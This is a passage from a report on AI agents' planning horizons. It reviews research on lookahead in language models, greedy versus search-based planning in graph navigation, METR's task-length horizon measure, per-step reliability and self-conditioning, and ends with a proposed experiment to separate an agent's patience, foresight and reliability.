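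*What's the plan?* (2026) tested a simpler intervention on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering each model's activity toward a different rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words leading to it. The paper also steered the models' answers to questions. A model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first, so choosing the article can require looking one word ahead.

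Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found less evidence of planning. They could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced that activity with activity from other text, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information stored there.

The two results are compatible. Steering shows that a model will follow a target researchers insert, while swapping activity tests whether it normally relies on a target of its own. Many models may therefore be able to write toward a chosen rhyme without usually choosing one at the line break.

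How far a network looks ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before each token contained about the tokens that followed. This information was mostly about the next few tokens in models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, but it included a good deal about later steps in models trained to find paths through a graph. The chess and Sokoban networks had likewise learned to look ahead in games where doing so helps. No single k describes such a network, and a lookahead of several words is weak evidence of whether an agent will foresee an action's result twenty steps later.

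### Greedy choices in a graph

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning acts as a greedy policy, always taking the action with the best immediate score. In effect, such an agent has k = 0 and a leaf value of zero.

They tested this with questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links connect people, places and other things. The agent starts at something named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. Each agent could see its available links and worked in a part of the graph that contained at least one route to the answer. The researchers kept the language model and the scoring the same and compared four ways of choosing a link:

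- **Single-step choice** takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far.
- **Lookahead** follows each link for two moves and adds up the scores, which corresponds to k = 1 on the hill.
- **FLARE**, the researchers' own method, simulates routes up to three moves long with Monte Carlo tree search. A language model rates whole routes, and the search uses the ratings to revise the values of the first moves. The agent then takes one action and plans again.

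Some first links were traps that scored among the best immediately but put the answer out of reach or much further away. The researchers identified the traps from the graph itself and made sure each question also had a first link that led to the answer.

| | Single-step choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
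| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search evaluates more routes than single-step choice, but it fell into more traps. It ranks routes by the same immediate scores, so it tends to keep routes that start well and discard those whose benefits come later. Looking one move further ahead cut the trap rate by more than half.

Patience can't explain this difference, because the return in these tests is an undiscounted sum. A later reward counts in full whenever a method looks far enough ahead to include it. The first choice also accounted for much of the gap in accuracy. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them all to start with a correct link, and they all failed when forced to start with a trap.

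The further improvement from lookahead to FLARE is harder to attribute to depth. FLARE looks one move deeper, but it also rates whole routes instead of adding up the scores for each link, and it explores the tree differently.

Better planning sometimes made up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues compared a small Llama model using FLARE with the much stronger GPT-4o using single-step choice, across three sets of questions and two agent designs. The small model scored higher in five of the six comparisons and 0.1 points lower in the sixth.

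They also prove that a fixed lookahead can still miss a lot. In an episode of H steps, an agent that counts only the next n rewards can miss at least

⌊(H − 1)/(n + 1)⌋

rewards of the largest possible size, where the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 101, it can miss 50 such rewards if it counts one reward at a time and 10 if it counts nine. The proof puts each reward just past the point where the agent stops looking, so it describes the worst case.

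### Does reasoning have to be greedy?

The single-step agent was defined to be greedy and did not reason freely before it acted. A language model that does can write out what might happen several steps later. The tests therefore show what happens when an agent relies on immediate scores, but they don't establish that every reasoning model does so.

Greedy choice isn't short-sighted if each score includes a good estimate of what follows, such as a learned leaf value. In the graph tests, the scores evidently left out too much of the future.

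A second experiment suggests that training can improve those estimates. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 200 household tasks in ALFWorld. An agent that reasoned and acted step by step succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting and had no separate search program, reached 77.4 percent, a difference of less than one task. The agents in *Back to the Definition* scored much higher after reinforcement learning, although the setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

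The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. The graph tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, and most of the ALFWorld tests used GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. The trap rates show how much the method of choosing can matter, but they don't estimate how often current agents make such mistakes.

### The task-length horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle. METR calls this measure the "time horizon"; this report calls it the task-length horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

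METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50 percent horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 percent. METR also reports the shorter horizon for 80 percent success.

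An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed far more or far less than half the time on a given two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon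 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

The exact horizons are much less certain than the upward trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty to the task suite then in use, which had only about 230 tasks and none over 30 hours. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

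Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

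Horizons also vary with the kind of work. The update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

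### Why it measures neither γ nor k

The task-length horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and an agent usually finishes the same task several times faster. The horizon doesn't measure patience, because the agent isn't choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

It doesn't measure lookahead depth either. A long task may consist of many steps that are each obvious once the previous one is done. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent could do this well by dealing with each problem as it appeared, without foreseeing the later ones. A chess puzzle that takes a person five minutes may require much more lookahead.

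A long task does require reliability. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, which falls to a given level s after

ln s / ln p

steps. The table shows the first step at which the chance of an error-free run falls below 50 or 80 percent.

| Reliability per step | Below 50% | Below 80% |
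|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 3 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 224 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,932 steps | 2,232 steps |

Raising an agent's reliability on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent lets it complete tasks ten times as long. If each minute of a person's work counted as one step, an agent would need a reliability of about 99.77 percent for a five-hour horizon and 99.97 percent for a forty-hour horizon. An agent could improve this much without becoming more patient or looking further ahead.

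Real agents can also notice and fix mistakes. If an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right corrected nine out of ten errors before they did harm, only 0.1 percent of its steps would ruin the task. Its 50 percent horizon would rise from 69 steps to 693. An agent that tests its own code can therefore complete much longer tasks than one that makes errors at the same rate but doesn't fix them.

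### Following a plan that someone else made

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested language models' reliability separately from their planning. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

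Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per turn would give the same result, so the model must have been less accurate on later turns than on the first.

Part of the decline came from the longer conversation. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors those answers contained, the more the model made on turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest it happens because models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far. Very large models handled the length of the conversation well but still made more errors when their earlier answers contained more.

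Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen3 models tested and let models complete more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, even very large models couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers. With reasoning, each model was measured by the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Reliability per step if errors are independent |
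|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Lookahead can't explain these differences, because there was nothing to plan. The differences also suggest another reading of earlier experiments in which models failed on long versions of simple puzzles. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, though some researchers had taken the failures as evidence that the models couldn't reason.

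Adding numbers is a narrow test, and each answer depended on a single fixed plan. In most real work, an agent can try different approaches, check its progress and use a calculator. Self-conditioning also appeared in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and a simulated online store, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

### Testing patience, foresight and reliability together

An agent that fails to get a distant reward may not have wanted it enough, may not have found it, or may have made a mistake on the way. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same agent a choice between a small reward soon and a large one at the end of a long route, and varying how much help it gets.

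In the first condition, the experimenter states both rewards and when they will arrive, and a program carries out whichever option the agent chooses, so only patience should affect the choice. In the second, the agent gets a map and has to work out where each route leads, but the program still carries out its choice. In the third, the agent receives the route to the large reward and has to follow every step itself, with no choice between rewards.

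| Agent's weakness | Rewards stated, program acts | Agent uses a map, program acts | Agent follows a given route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Small reward | Small reward | Completes the route |
| Short foresight | Large reward | Small reward | Completes the route |
| Low reliability | Large reward | Large reward | Makes an error on the way |

In the second condition, the experimenter should make the large reward harder to find without delaying it, for example by adding more side routes to the map. If the reward were also delayed, a change in the agent's choice could come from either the harder search or the longer wait.

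It also matters that the program, rather than the agent, carries out the first two choices. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps. If it knew this and had to follow the route itself, it should prefer a reward of 1 now to any reward below about 2.7 at the end. Even if it were perfectly patient, its reliability would act like a discount factor of 0.99, just as a risk of stopping does.

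Patience would be the hardest part to measure in a language model. Telling the model to earn as many points as possible would in effect set γ = 1, and the test would measure obedience. The instructions would have to leave open how to weigh earlier rewards against later ones, and the rewards would have to affect the model's choices. It is also unclear what counts as a delay for a language model, so the experimenter would have to vary the number of tokens, turns and hours separately. Reversing the order of the options would show whether the model favored whichever option it saw first.
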